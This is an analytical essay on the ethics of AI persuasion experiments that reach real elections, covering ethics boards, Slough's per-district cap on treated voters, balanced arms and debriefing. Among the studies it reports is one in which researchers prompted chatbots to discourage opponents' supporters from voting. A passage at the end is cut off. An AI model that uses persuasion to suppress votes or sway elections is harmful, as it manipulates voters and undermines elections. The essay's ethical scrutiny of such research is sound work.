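Some of the largest AI persuasion studies go through boards inside the organisations that run them. Google DeepMind's board, the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC), supervised the company's manipulation study of 10,101 people. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as an internal board chaired by independent academics. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) add in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* that outside academics also serve on it. Outside members probably make the committee more independent than a panel of employees would be, but it still operates within the company whose products it helps to test.

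The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has a Research Assurance Board. This board approved the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), as did an ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute. An internal committee of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reviewed *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people find out whether they are talking to an AI. The committee checked research ethics and data protection under the Responsible Research Framework. It is unclear whether this committee and the Research Assurance Board are the same body.

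The public therefore knows that these boards exist and a little about who sits on them or what they review. Neither Google DeepMind nor the institute appears to have published the criteria its reviewers apply, so an outsider cannot tell whether the reviewers would ask how close an election is or how many participants live in one district.

The question is practical for the institute because its researchers have studied actions with effects outside the questionnaire. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots persuade British adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament. In their second experiment, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. A few extra signatures may be harmless, but published criteria would show how reviewers decide whether they are.

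The Ada Lovelace Institute found that many corporate committees keep their procedures and decisions private to protect trade secrets, and require outside experts to sign strict non-disclosure agreements.

### May research change who wins?

In an invented election for mayor, Adams would beat Baker by 4,030 votes to 3,970 if no study took place. Researchers recruit 2,000 of the town's voters, who agree to discuss the election with a chatbot that gives accurate, sourced information about both candidates. A net 40 of them switch from Adams to Baker, who wins by 4,010 to 3,990. The study changed who became mayor, even though every participant consented and the chatbot told no lies.

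People who think research should leave outcomes untouched would object to this study. As Desposato describes their reasoning, an election is zero-sum, so any change that helps one group hurts another. A typical health trial, by contrast, benefits some people and gives the rest at least the usual care. The objection applies even if the information given to voters is accurate, because Adams's supporters lose the election either way.

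Taken literally, though, this position would forbid almost any study that reaches voters, because even a neutral reminder to vote can change the totals. Desposato notes that a shift in vote share can affect a party's fundraising and its choice of future candidates even when the winner stays the same. A more workable version would forbid only studies with a realistic chance of changing who wins. It would stop the experiment in this town but allow it where Adams was ahead by 2,000 votes. Researchers would then learn less about close races, where voters may behave differently.

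Others would let researchers exert any influence that an ordinary citizen lawfully could. A resident of the town could build the same chatbot and offer it to the neighbours, so it seems odd to forbid a university from doing so. A Stanford spokesperson defended the Montana mailing on similar grounds, calling it research protected by the US First Amendment.

The accurate chatbot passes this test, but so would many misleading ones, because election law often permits half-truths. The accurate version must therefore be acceptable for some reason other than its legality. Researchers may also have far more reach than a typical resident. Desposato reports that political scientists have sometimes spent more money and contacted more voters than the real candidates. APSA leaves its members free to campaign in their private lives but holds their research to a higher standard, and warns that obeying the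 law is not always enough.

Consent is another possible justification. It works well for the 2,000 participants, but about 6,000 other people voted in the election and never agreed to let a study influence it. Researchers could hardly get permission from a whole town. Desposato suggests substitutes, including panels of citizens who judge a proposed study and public announcements that let people opt out. Opting out of the conversations would not protect anyone from the election result, so a panel seems more useful here, since it could at least refuse on the town's behalf.

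Finally, researchers may argue that the study benefits the public. Voters who know more about both candidates can make a better choice, and Baker's victory may reflect what the town wants when it is well informed. This is a serious argument for accepting the new result, but it depends on the chatbot being balanced as well as accurate. A chatbot that mentioned only Adams's real failures could also move 40 votes without saying anything false. Someone has to decide which facts matter, and the two campaigns would almost certainly disagree.

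The safest general rule is to keep studies away from races they could decide, because then nobody has to settle whether the town is better off with Baker. Researchers still need participants' consent and owe them accurate information, however safe the seat is.

### What the public and political scientists accept

In 2015, Desposato asked 3,000 US adults and almost 1,600 political scientists to judge invented experiments. In one, a researcher mails flyers to registered voters and observes their behaviour. The descriptions varied at random in whether the recipients had consented and whether the flyer reminded them to floss, reminded them to vote, or told them that a candidate had a drink-driving offence.

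On a scale from 1 to 7, the political scientists' average rating for flyer studies fell from 5.33 with consent to 3.48 without it. The public's average fell less, from 5.27 to 4.47, and 55% of people still found the studies without consent at least somewhat acceptable. Many were less keen to take part in such a study themselves.

| Topic of the flyer | Public who would rather not take part, with consent | Public who would rather not take part, without consent |
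|---|---|---|
| Flossing | 14% | 29% |
| Reminder to vote | 16% | 20% |
| Candidate's drink-driving offence | 30% | 46% |

The drink-driving flyer resembles a chatbot that gives accurate but one-sided information. Consent made the flyer more welcome, but 30% still did not want to be involved.

The political scientists also rated studies that could affect an election 0.58 points lower. The public's ratings fell by less, and Desposato could not distinguish that drop from chance. The number of people in the study had no measurable effect on either group's ratings. In a separate scenario, researchers posed as customers or other private citizens. Telling people the truth afterwards and letting them delete their data did not make the deception any more acceptable.

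This is limited evidence that the public doesn't mind research affecting elections. Respondents imagined being participants, not voters whose candidate had lost because of an experiment. The survey also predates modern chatbots, which, unlike a flyer, can answer objections and press a point. Only 11% of the political scientists who received the survey completed it, and people who had run experiments were probably overrepresented. These experimenters tended to be more lenient, so the profession as a whole may be stricter than the figures suggest.

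### Studies run with a campaign

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by studying a campaign that would have used AI anyway. APSA's principle on political impact does not usually apply to studies of what other organisations do. The researchers are responsible only for what their involvement changed, as with Facebook's reminder to vote.

Suppose a campaign plans chatbot conversations with 20,000 voters, and every 100 conversations win it two extra votes. Researchers ask it to leave out 2,000 of those voters, chosen at random, as a control group. The campaign now gains 360 votes instead of 400. The study is responsible for that 40-vote difference, while the campaign is responsible for the 360 votes it won.

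Randomisation can change more than this if a campaign normally chooses whom to contact. Suppose it has a list of 40,000 voters but can afford only 20,000 conversations. Without the experiment, it would talk to the half it considered easiest to persuade and win 400 votes, or two per 100 conversations. For the experiment, it picks 20,000 names at random from the whole list, so about 10,000 come from each half. If conversations with the less persuadable half win only one vote per 100, the campaign wins about 200 + 100 = 300 votes instead of 400.

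Both plans include the same number of conversations, but the study changes who has them. About 10,000 people lose a conversation they would have had, and another 10,000 gain one. The campaign ends up 100 votes worse off. If its opponent wins by 50, the experiment has decided the election, even though the researchers never persuaded anyone themselves.

This reasoning holds only if the campaign would have gone ahead without the researchers. A plan and a budget that predate their involvement would be good evidence of this. If the researchers pay for the conversations, supply the model or improve its prompts, they are also responsible for the extra votes that result. APSA does not accept an organisation as a genuine partner if researchers created and funded it to run their experiments. The results can also affect the election if the researchers share them before election day and the campaign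 switches to its most persuasive chatbot.

Voters may have little say in such research. In APSA's terms, a researcher who encourages a politician to try a canvassing technique engages the politician directly but the voters only indirectly. The politician's agreement could therefore meet the general consent requirement, and researchers need only consider whether to ask the voters as well.

A partnership is not always justified just because the campaign would have acted anyway. APSA suggests that researchers probably could not justify working with a government to study torture techniques. A campaign whose chatbot lies to voters is a much milder case, but researchers who help it compare lies are still helping it deceive people. When the chatbot is accurate, the main harm may fall on the control group, who miss information they could have used, which is a reason to leave out no more people than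 the study needs.

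## How many voters can be treated before an election result is at risk?

APSA's guidance sets no size limit for experiments on elections. In *Making a Difference* (2024), Tara Slough, a political scientist at New York University, offers a way to calculate one before a study begins. Her method is to work out the most votes an experiment could change in a district and compare that number with the likely margin of victory. If the number is too large, the researchers should treat fewer people there or run the study elsewhere.

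### The most votes a study could change

The calculation starts with saturation, the share of a district's registered voters whose treatment the experiment changes. If the chatbot conversations would not happen without the study, researchers count the people who have one, leaving out the control group, and divide by the number of registered voters. If a campaign would have held conversations anyway, they instead count the voters who gain or lose one because of the randomisation.

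Slough then considers how each treated person could respond, based on whether they vote for the favourite, the candidate who would win without the study. Someone who would have voted for the favourite without treatment may still do so or may not. Someone who would not have voted for the favourite may now do so or may still not. Voting for a rival, spoiling the ballot and staying at home all count as not voting for the favourite.

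Slough makes no estimate of how likely these changes are. She assumes that everyone who could change does, and that they all move in the same direction. This gives the maximum aggregate electoral impact (MAEI), the largest share of a district's votes that an experiment could change under stated assumptions. Like saturation, it is a share of registered voters. If S is the saturation and a is the share of treated people who would have voted for the favourite without the study, then:

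MAEI = S × a or S × (1 − a), whichever is larger

When all the treated people support the favourite, a is 1 and the MAEI equals the saturation. When exactly half do, the MAEI is at its minimum, half the saturation. Researchers rarely know a in advance, but they can set it to 1 to be safe. They can then calculate the MAEI from just the number of people they plan to treat and the number of registered voters.

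### Comparing it with the margin

A voter who switches sides changes the gap between two candidates by two votes. In the invented race for mayor, Adams led Baker by 60 votes, 4,030 to 3,970. If 31 Adams voters had switched, Baker would have won by 4,001 to 3,999. Slough therefore compares the winning margin with twice the MAEI. This is cautious, because a supporter who stays at home narrows the gap by only one vote.

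The margin must also be expressed as a share of registered voters. If half of them turn out, a ten-point lead among those who vote is a five-point lead among registered voters.

Nobody knows the margin before the election, so researchers need a forecast that gives a range of possible results. Slough takes the 5th percentile of the predicted margin, which means the forecast gives only a 5% chance of a closer race. The study may go ahead only if:

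2 × MAEI < 5th percentile of the predicted winning margin

A study that just passes has less than a 5% chance of changing the winner, because the race would have to be unusually close and the treatment would have to work at or near its theoretical maximum, which Slough considers highly unlikely. She also warns that passing doesn't make a study ethical, because the rule covers only who wins.

With 2,000 people treated in the mayoral race, the forecast margin would have to exceed 4,000 votes in the worst case. A lead of 2,000 votes would not be enough, even though it may seem comfortable in a town where 8,000 people vote.

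### An invented district

Suppose a district has 500,000 registered voters and a 5th-percentile margin of 8%, or 40,000 votes. In the worst case, all the treated people support the favourite and switch to the runner-up. Each switch cuts the margin by two votes, so researchers must treat fewer than 20,000 people. If only half of the treated people would have supported the favourite, the limit doubles.

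| 5th-percentile margin | In votes | Limit in the worst case | Limit if support is evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 40,000 | Fewer than 20,000 people | Fewer than 40,000 people |
| 2% | 10,000 | Fewer than 5,000 people | Fewer than 10,000 people |
| Forecast includes a tie | 0 | Nobody | Nobody |

The number of people researchers can safely treat depends on the forecast's uncertainty as well as the expected lead. Suppose a forecaster expects the favourite to win by 5% of registered voters, and the possible results follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation (SD) is 1 point, the 5th percentile is about 3.4%, and researchers can treat almost 8,400 people in the worst case. If the SD is 4 points, the 5th percentile is below zero, so the favourite might lose and researchers can't treat anyone.

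The limits in the last column are safe only if the treated people who don't support the favourite would otherwise have voted for the runner-up. Suppose researchers treat 39,000 people in the 8% district, half of them supporters of the favourite and half people who don't usually vote. If the 19,500 supporters switch to the runner-up, the gap narrows by 39,000 votes. If the 19,500 non-voters also turn out for the runner-up, the total rises to 58,500, well over 40,000, even though the study passes the rule. Most districts have plenty of non-voters, so the worst-case limit is better unless researchers know how their participants usually vote.

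The Montana mailer far exceeded all of these limits. Its saturation was 15.2%, so twice the MAEI was 30.5% in the worst case, or 205,560 votes. That is 55% of the number of people who voted, so the rule would have required a forecast that the winner would almost certainly lead by more than 55 percentage points.

### Why not use the effects that past studies measured?

Assuming that every participant will change their vote may be far too cautious. Even the petition chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested raised the share of people who signed by only about 20 percentage points. If researchers assumed that at most one participant in five would switch, they could treat five times as many people.

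Slough rejects this shortcut mainly because past studies report averages. A message might raise the favourite's share by five points in half the districts and lower it by five in the rest. The average effect would be zero, yet the message could change the winner in several districts. Past studies also tend to measure support for the incumbent or one party, and these may not be the contenders for first place. A treatment may also push people in the opposite direction to what researchers expect.

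This is a good argument against relying on a published average. It is weaker against a researcher who has detailed results for many kinds of voters and assumes, say, that no more than half of them will switch. But the researcher would have to defend that figure before the study, possibly for a model that nobody has tested on voters.

The extreme assumption also does little to restrict research in a large, predictable district. By the standard formula, a study needs about 400 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, and about 6,300 in each to detect 0.05 SD. Both studies fit within the worst-case limit of the 8% district, but only the smaller one fits within that of the 2% district.

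### What happens when researchers apply the rule

Slough tested the rule in a simulation based on Colorado's 2018 elections. She used a published forecast for the seven US House seats and built a simple forecast for the 65 State House seats from party registration and earlier results. Under these forecasts, a tie was possible in 33 of the 65 State House races and 2 of the 7 US House races, so researchers could not have treated anyone in those races under the rule.

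The margin a study needs depends heavily on district size. The average State House district had 55,472 registered voters and the average US House district had 505,812, according to Slough's 2023 supplement to *Making a Difference*. A study that treats 1,000 people would need a 5th-percentile margin above 3.6% in the State House race, but only above 0.4% in the US House race.

Slough found that in the remaining one-sided races, researchers could treat enough individuals for a useful experiment but few whole precincts, especially in State House districts. She calls her State House forecasts naive, so a better model might have allowed experiments in some of the 33 races and ruled out other races.

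Researchers seem to rarely do this arithmetic. Slough searched two public registries where social scientists file plans for their studies and found 129 experiments on real elections. Only two of the plans discussed whether the experiment could change the outcome. Some researchers may have considered this without writing it down. Practice may also have improved, because most of the plans predate the principles that APSA adopted in 2020.

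Published papers often lack the necessary numbers too. Slough could estimate the average MAEI for only six of 14 experiments that gave voters information about politicians' performance. In one of them, a team in the Philippines visited every household in the villages it treated, and the average MAEI may have been as high as 59%. At 59%, no margin would be large enough, because twice that is more than the whole electorate.

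### When the influence spreads

The calculation so far assumes that only treated people can change their votes. If a participant may repeat the chatbot's arguments at home, researchers should count every voter in the household. If each home has two voters and researchers treat one of them, each treated person puts two votes at risk, so researchers can treat only half as many people.

Influence can also spread further. Slough's method lets researchers state what share of the remaining voters might respond to the treatment, and adds those voters to the total. Suppose researchers treat 5,000 people in the invented district with the 8% margin. If the arguments could also sway 1% of the other 495,000 voters, the total rises to 9,950 people and the study still passes. At 5%, the total rises to 29,750 and the study fails. The study stops passing when the share reaches about 3%.

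If the treatment could reach every voter, the study can never pass in a contested election, because the MAEI includes every vote for the favourite. The favourite's lead can't be larger than that.

Nobody can list the people who read public AI posts, as on r/changemyview. View counts don't solve the problem, because researchers need an upper limit on the number of readers in each district before they post anything, and a public page has no such limit. Public posts about a live contest therefore can't satisfy the rule unless researchers assume a limit on readership that they can't enforce.

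This may be too strict for a single comment on a large international forum, since most of its readers will live outside any one district. It seems more reasonable for a local Facebook group in the week before a council election. To study AI in group discussions, researchers could set up a private forum for recruited participants. They could then count the members and their households, although members could still copy the arguments elsewhere.

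The effects of private conversations spread too, but the worst-case assumption leaves some room for this. Suppose 5,000 conversations change the votes of 4% of participants, or 200 people, and their friends add another 800 changed votes. The total of 1,000 is still far below the 5,000 that researchers have allowed for. The Facebook researchers estimated roughly the same ratio of four friends to one participant for their reminder to vote, so ordinary conversation probably won't push the total over the limit, though this isn't guaranteed.

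One of the Facebook researchers told Slough that, without the experiment, the company would have shown everyone the reminder with friends' faces. If so, the study changed what Facebook showed to only about 0.9% of the country's registered voters. If those voters were spread evenly, the study would still have failed the worst-case rule wherever the 5th-percentile margin was below about 1.8%, even without counting any effect on their friends.

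### A sampling procedure for AI studies

Researchers who want to talk with real voters about real politics could use this method to plan recruitment. They would first list every contest on the participants' next ballot, including referendums. A conversation about rent control could affect votes for a mayor who opposes it, as well as votes in a referendum on rent control.

A study can be safe for one contest and risky for another. In 1998, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green used letters, phone calls and visits to encourage 18,580 voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to vote. The city's ballots covered 18 contests, from governor to sheriff. Slough found that the governor's race passed her rule. But the race for state attorney general was decided by 2,684 votes, and the experiment could in theory have changed the margin by 37,160. Slough thinks the experiment is very unlikely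 to have changed the result, because its measured effects on turnout were modest.

The result of some ballots depends on more than one threshold. A referendum may be valid only if enough people vote, so a study could change the outcome by affecting turnout alone. Under proportional representation, a few votes can decide which party gets the last seat. A 2013 experiment in the Philippines held town-hall meetings in neighbourhoods with about 99,000 of the country's 52 million registered voters. The votes of only about 0.02% of registered voters decided the last seat, and Slough's MAEI for the experiment was roughly ten times that. She therefore recommends working in contests where the candidate with the most votes wins a single seat.

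Researchers then need a forecast for each contest. If there are no published polls, they can fit a model to past margins, as Slough did for Colorado, and use the model's past errors to judge how wrong the forecast might be. They should exclude any contest whose forecast range includes a tie. They should also recheck the forecasts just before the study starts, because a race can change after they choose it, as one did in Montana.

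The next step is to set a limit for each remaining contest. Participants belong to several districts at once, and the smallest contest often sets the limit:

| Invented contest | Registered voters | 5th-percentile margin | Most people researchers can treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House seat | 500,000 | 8% | 19,999 |
| State House seat | 55,000 | 4% | 1,099 |
| City referendum | 30,000 | 1% | 149 |

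A city resident who can vote in all three contests counts towards all three limits, so researchers can treat no more than 149 people in the city, however safe the US House seat is. If they expect participants to discuss the conversation at home, they should divide 149 by the average number of voters per household.

To enforce the limits, researchers have to know where participants vote. They could ask for each participant's postcode during recruitment, use it to work out the district, and then delete the postcode, since it is more identifying than the district. Once a district reaches its limit, they stop recruiting there. Slough also suggests reporting the calculations in grant applications, study plans and papers, which would let other people check them.

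A study in many districts needs more caution than the rule requires. If the forecasts are accurate, about two races in 40 will turn out closer than their 5th-percentile margins. Researchers who stay well below each limit have some protection against this. Persuasion may also last until the following election. The MAEI will be the same then if the district's boundaries haven't changed, but the race may be closer. Districts with volatile results are therefore a poor choice even when the current race looks safe.

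### Small samples spread over a large area

Few AI persuasion studies appear to report a plan like this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which covers three large survey experiments, lists three ethics approvals, informed consent and preregistration. These are valuable protections, but they don't limit how many participants live in one district. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited participants through the online research platform Prolific and analysed answers from almost 18,000 people across their two experiments. They also appear to have set no limit by district.

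Recruiting nationally already protects elections to some extent. If researchers recruit 10,000 people evenly across the 435 US House districts and treat half of them, they treat about 11 or 12 people in each. Even if all of them switched candidates, a district's margin would change by fewer than 25 votes. The argument for dispersed samples is that a study can include thousands of people without treating many in any one place.

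For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 from online panels and encouraged some of them to follow five social media creators from August to December 2024. Among participants whom the researchers paid to answer quizzes about their creators, those assigned mostly political, progressive creators became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. The experiment therefore probably changed some real votes.

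If the participants were spread evenly, there would be only about 11 in each House district and 94 in each state, including the control groups. In an average state, the study could have changed the presidential result only if the margin had been below about 190 votes. The researchers did not pay for any of the videos, so the experiment gave the creators some extra viewers but added no political content of its own to the platforms.

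One result from the experiment supports Slough's refusal to assume a direction. Participants paid to follow creators with no political content became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think this happened because these participants spent more time on social media when right-leaning content was popular. A researcher who assumed this placebo was harmless would have missed the political effect.

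A sample concentrated in one state can still be small relative to that state's electorate. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) had about 2,400 participants in California, where about 23 million people were registered to vote, so twice the MAEI for a statewide contest was at most about 0.02%.

The argument is much weaker for local contests. Before Brazil's 2016 municipal elections, researchers gave information about local government to 2,400 voters in 46 municipalities, about 52 in each and less than 1% of the registered voters in every one. But one mayoral race was decided by five votes, so the experiment could have changed the result, although nobody can tell whether it did. Slough found that only 11 of the 46 municipalities passed her rule when the previous election's margins alone were used to predict how close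 the races would be. Those margins were poor predictors, so more municipalities might have passed with a better forecast.

Online panels may also be unevenly spread, with many more members in some districts than the average. A panel could have many members in a university town, for example, where treating a few dozen of them might be enough to affect a council election. Researchers can easily check for this by counting treated participants in each district after a pilot. For a national survey experiment with a few thousand people, that count and a list of very close local races would probably be enough, without a full forecast for every contest.

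### What researchers lose by avoiding close races

Voters in a close race may respond differently to a chatbot than voters in a safe district. They have probably seen more advertising and heard more arguments, so a chatbot may have little to add. But they may also pay more attention to what it tells them, because their votes are more likely to matter. A study in safe districts can't show which effect is larger.

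The mix of voters differs as well. A safe district usually has a large majority for one party, so a sample from it contains few supporters of the other. Researchers can partly correct this by recruiting in districts that are safe for each party and weighting the answers to match the mix of voters in a competitive district. But weighting can't recreate a competitive district's campaign, and a Democrat in a heavily Republican district may also differ from one in an evenly divided district in ways a questionnaire doesn't capture.

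Slough accepts that her rule makes results harder to generalise, but argues that safe races are still worth studying. Political scientists often compare places where a candidate barely won with places where a similar candidate barely lost, even though this method covers only close races. Slough sees no obvious reason to consider landslides less informative than close races.

That is a fair defence of studying safe seats in general, but it is weaker when the purpose is to find out whether AI could swing a close election, because close races are the ones that matter. Safe seats are better suited to comparing two models or two persuasion techniques. The effect may be larger or smaller in a close race, but the model that is more persuasive in a safe seat will often be more persuasive there too.

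Applying the result to closer races means extrapolating beyond the data, but researchers could look for a warning sign by comparing the districts they are allowed to use. If the chatbot's effect is about the same at an expected margin of 40% as at 10%, they have some reason to think it would be similar at 2%. If the effect changes steadily as races get closer, they should be much more careful about applying the result to close ones.

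The preference for large, predictable districts may also keep researchers out of the elections where AI persuasion would be most effective. Voters tend to know least about the candidates in local contests, so a chatbot may influence them most there. But these contests often have small electorates and no polls, so the rule allows few or no participants.

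## Do balanced arms, timing and debriefing undo the effect?

Slough's limits allow for the worst case, in which every participant changes their vote in the same direction. Researchers can also try to prevent that case by persuading equal groups towards opposing sides so that the changes cancel out, running the study when no vote is near, or debriefing participants before they vote. These precautions usually make a changed election result less likely, but how much they help depends on details that researchers often learn only from the study itself.

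### Balanced arms

In balanced assignment, researchers randomly divide participants into equal groups, called arms, and try to persuade each arm to support a different side. Suppose 1,000 voters talk with a chatbot that supports Adams, and another 1,000 talk with one that supports Baker. In the first arm, 4% switch from Baker to Adams, and in the second, 2% switch from Adams to Baker. Adams gains a net 20 votes and Baker loses 20, so the margin changes by 40. If all 2,000 voters had talked with the pro-Adams chatbot, 80 would have switched and the margin would have changed by 160.

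Balance therefore cancels only equal effects, and the headline result of such an experiment doesn't reveal whether the effects were equal. Researchers usually compare the two arms after the conversations, which adds the effects together. The impact on the election depends on the difference between them. In the example, support for Adams ends up 6 points higher in one arm than in the other, but other pairs of effects would produce the same 6 points:

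| Switch to Adams in the pro-Adams arm | Switch to Baker in the pro-Baker arm | Difference between the arms | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 6 points | 0 votes |
| 4% | 2% | 6 points | 40 votes |
| 6% | 0% | 6 points | 120 votes |

To tell these cases apart, researchers need a control group that talks about something else. Without one, they can compare each participant's answers before and after the conversation, though answers may also change for reasons unrelated to it.

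Equal arms also tend to help whichever candidate is behind. Suppose Adams has 70% support in a district, each arm has 1,000 people, and each chatbot persuades 5% of its candidate's opponents to switch. The pro-Baker arm contains 700 Adams supporters, of whom 35 switch. The pro-Adams arm contains 300 Baker supporters, of whom 15 switch. Adams's margin shrinks by 40 votes even though the two chatbots are equally persuasive. In an evenly divided district, the effects would cancel. Balance therefore works best in close races, where an unexpected difference between the chatbots could also most easily change the result.

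The effects must also cancel within each district. If all the pro-Adams conversations took place in one town and all the pro-Baker ones in another, equal effects would cancel nationally but could change the result in both towns. Random assignment makes this very unlikely, but it can leave small groups uneven. With ten participants in a district and a coin toss for each, the split is 7 to 3 or worse about a third of the time. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning half the participants in each district to each side.

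### Four experiments on real votes

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested how well chatbots could persuade voters in three national elections and on a state ballot measure. For the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans online. Each participant named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate and explained why. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to support Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

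The researchers told the chatbot to be polite and fact-based, and gave it the participant's preferred candidate and stated likelihood of voting. Its two goals were to raise support for its own candidate and to influence turnout, by encouraging people who already supported that candidate to vote and discouraging the opponent's supporters from voting. For the opponent's supporters, the researchers suggested arguments in the prompt, such as that one vote would make no difference or that abstaining could be a form of protest.

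The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland without the instruction to discourage voting. The last column of the table compares the two arms. For example, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot than with the pro-Trump one.

| Election | Participants in each arm | When | Difference between the arms in support for each candidate |
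|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 1,174 pro-Harris, 1,132 pro-Trump | August 22 to September 5, 2024 | Harris 3.1 points, Trump 2.2 points |
| Canadian parliament | 761 pro-Carney, 769 pro-Poilievre | Before the April 2025 election | Carney 8.4 points, Poilievre 9.8 points |
| Polish president | 1,072 pro-Trzaskowski, 1,046 pro-Nawrocki | Before the first round in May 2025 | Trzaskowski 9.5 points, Nawrocki 6.3 points |

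The Canadian and Polish effects were measured with chatbots that had the standard instructions. About half of the Canadians and three-quarters of the Poles talked with altered versions instead, such as one that the researchers had told not to use facts.

Even the US effect is large for politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Lin and colleagues suggest that the US effect may have been smaller than the others because Americans had already heard so much about Trump. They also think that trying to win over opponents while discouraging them from voting may have sent a mixed message.

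The before-and-after answers show roughly how well the US arms cancelled out. Support for Harris rose by 2.13 points in the pro-Harris arm, or about 25 people, and support for Trump rose by 1.41 points in the pro-Trump arm, or about 16 people. If all these people had switched from the other candidate and voted that way, Harris would have gained a net 9 votes, changing the margin by 18. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

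The fourth experiment was much less balanced. In the week before the November 2024 election, the researchers recruited 501 people for a study of Question 4, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents talked with a chatbot that argued for a yes vote or a control chatbot that argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong supporters got the control chatbot or one that argued for a no vote. Everyone in between got a yes or a no chatbot. Because the sample contained more strong supporters than strong opponents, 205 people heard arguments for no and 145 heard arguments for yes.

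This design has a scientific purpose, since someone who already rates a measure at 100 out of 100 can't move any higher. It also produced large effects, shifting support by roughly 10 to 23 points out of 100, depending on the group. But if one in ten people in each arm had changed their vote, the no side would have gained about 6 votes net, changing the margin by 12. The researchers could have put 175 people in each arm by giving a yes chatbot to 125 of the 193 people in the middle instead of 95, although strong opponents and strong supporters might still have responded differently from each other.

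### How long the US effect lasted

Lin and colleagues questioned 1,936 of the US participants again between October 4 and November 2, on average 41 days after the conversation. They estimated that about a third (34%) of the immediate change in candidate preference remained. That would fall to a quarter if everyone who didn't return for the follow-up had gone back to their original view.

This method follows individuals, so it may also pick up changes the chatbot didn't cause. Comparing the randomised arms avoids that problem but is less precise. By that comparison, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, which was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

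At the follow-up, people from the pro-Harris arm were still 3.0 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people from the pro-Trump arm, but the corresponding difference in support for Trump had fallen to 0.04 points. Both estimates are imprecise, and a comparison between arms can't show which candidate gained overall. But they illustrate a weakness of balanced assignment: two effects that cancel on the day of the study may then fade at different speeds.

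### Which safeguards did these experiments have?

The experiments' small size probably protected the elections more than anything else. Even if all 2,306 US participants had lived in one state and switched to the same candidate, the margin would have changed by 4,612 votes, and every state was decided by more than that. In Poland, Karol Nawrocki won the runoff by about 370,000 votes, and the study could have changed the margin by at most 4,236.

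Canada is a harder case because voters elect a member of parliament in each of 343 districts. Spread evenly, the 1,530 participants would come to four or five per district, too few for the arms' effects to cancel reliably. In Terrebonne, Quebec, a recount put the Liberal candidate ahead of the Bloc Québécois by one vote, so one participant there could have decided the seat. Balance between the two main parties would have given little protection, because the runner-up belonged to neither. A Bloc voter who switched to the Liberals would have changed the margin by two votes, and a Liberal who switched to the Conservatives would have offset only one of them.

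When a referee noted that the researchers had not measured actual behaviour, they replied in the journal's *Peer Review File* that they had deliberately debriefed participants before polling day so that the study would not influence how anyone voted. This left them with only what people said they would do. They also withheld the conversation transcripts and the chatbot's full code because others could use them to train more persuasive models. Other researchers can request these materials, and the prompts, numerical data and analysis code are public.

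The instruction to discourage voting worked in the opposite direction. The researchers found no measurable drop in people's stated likelihood of voting, so the instruction may have done little harm. But equal arms would not have made it harmless. If 20 supporters of each candidate had stayed at home, the presidential margin would have been the same, but 40 people would have given up their vote in every contest on the ballot. The researchers dropped the instruction for the Canadian study because, they said, it might have made the chatbot less persuasive. They did not mention harm to voters.

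An ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classed the US study as exempt. Participants knew they were talking with an AI, but the researchers told them it was neutral. According to a Nature Asia press summary (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but this does not match the instructions that the US participants read. This matters because APSA's exception for laboratory experiments assumes that participants are informed.

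### Waiting until after the vote, or using someone else's election

Running a study well before an election gives persuasion time to fade and researchers time to correct mistakes. The US conversations ended two months before election day. The Massachusetts conversations took place in the final week, so any protection had to come from the debriefing and the small sample.

Researchers can remove the risk to a particular election by waiting until the polls have closed and then asking people how they would vote if it took place again. But the result itself changes opinions. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, questioned US voters before and after the 2024 election. Their AI-written material raised trust in elections before the vote, but they found no lasting effect of the same size afterwards. They think this fits the "winner effect",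 in which people trust an election more once their own side has won. A test run after the vote may therefore measure persuasion among people whose views have just changed for another reason. Those people also no longer have a decision to make, and may be less willing to reconsider a vote they have already cast.

Another option is to use an old election from a different country. *The search engine manipulation effect* (Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, 2015) describes experiments in which Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the main candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. Participants researched the candidates with a mock search engine that returned real web pages. One group saw pages favouring Gillard first, another saw pages favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw a mixed order. After three laboratory experiments with 102 people each, the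 researchers repeated the test online with 2,100 people across the United States.

These experiments could hardly affect the election, which was already over and in which very few participants could have voted. They also shifted participants strongly towards whichever candidate the search ranking favoured. But the participants knew almost nothing about Gillard or Abbott, so nearly everything they learned came from the search results.

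During India's 2014 parliamentary election, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided people who had not yet voted and gave them rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. The rankings still shifted preferences, but by much less than in the American experiments. Familiarity with the candidates is a plausible reason, and it fits the small US effect that Lin and colleagues found. But the country, the number of candidates and the participants also differed, so the comparison can't prove it.

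A foreign election is therefore a good choice for comparing two chatbots or testing whether a technique works at all, but it is a poor guide to how many votes the technique would change at home and will probably overstate the number. The Indian experiment came closer to estimating that number, but only by exposing a real election to the treatment. Its three opposing groups offered some protection but had the same weakness as in Canada, because 2,150 people spread over 543 constituencies is about four in each.

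### Can a debriefing reverse persuasion?

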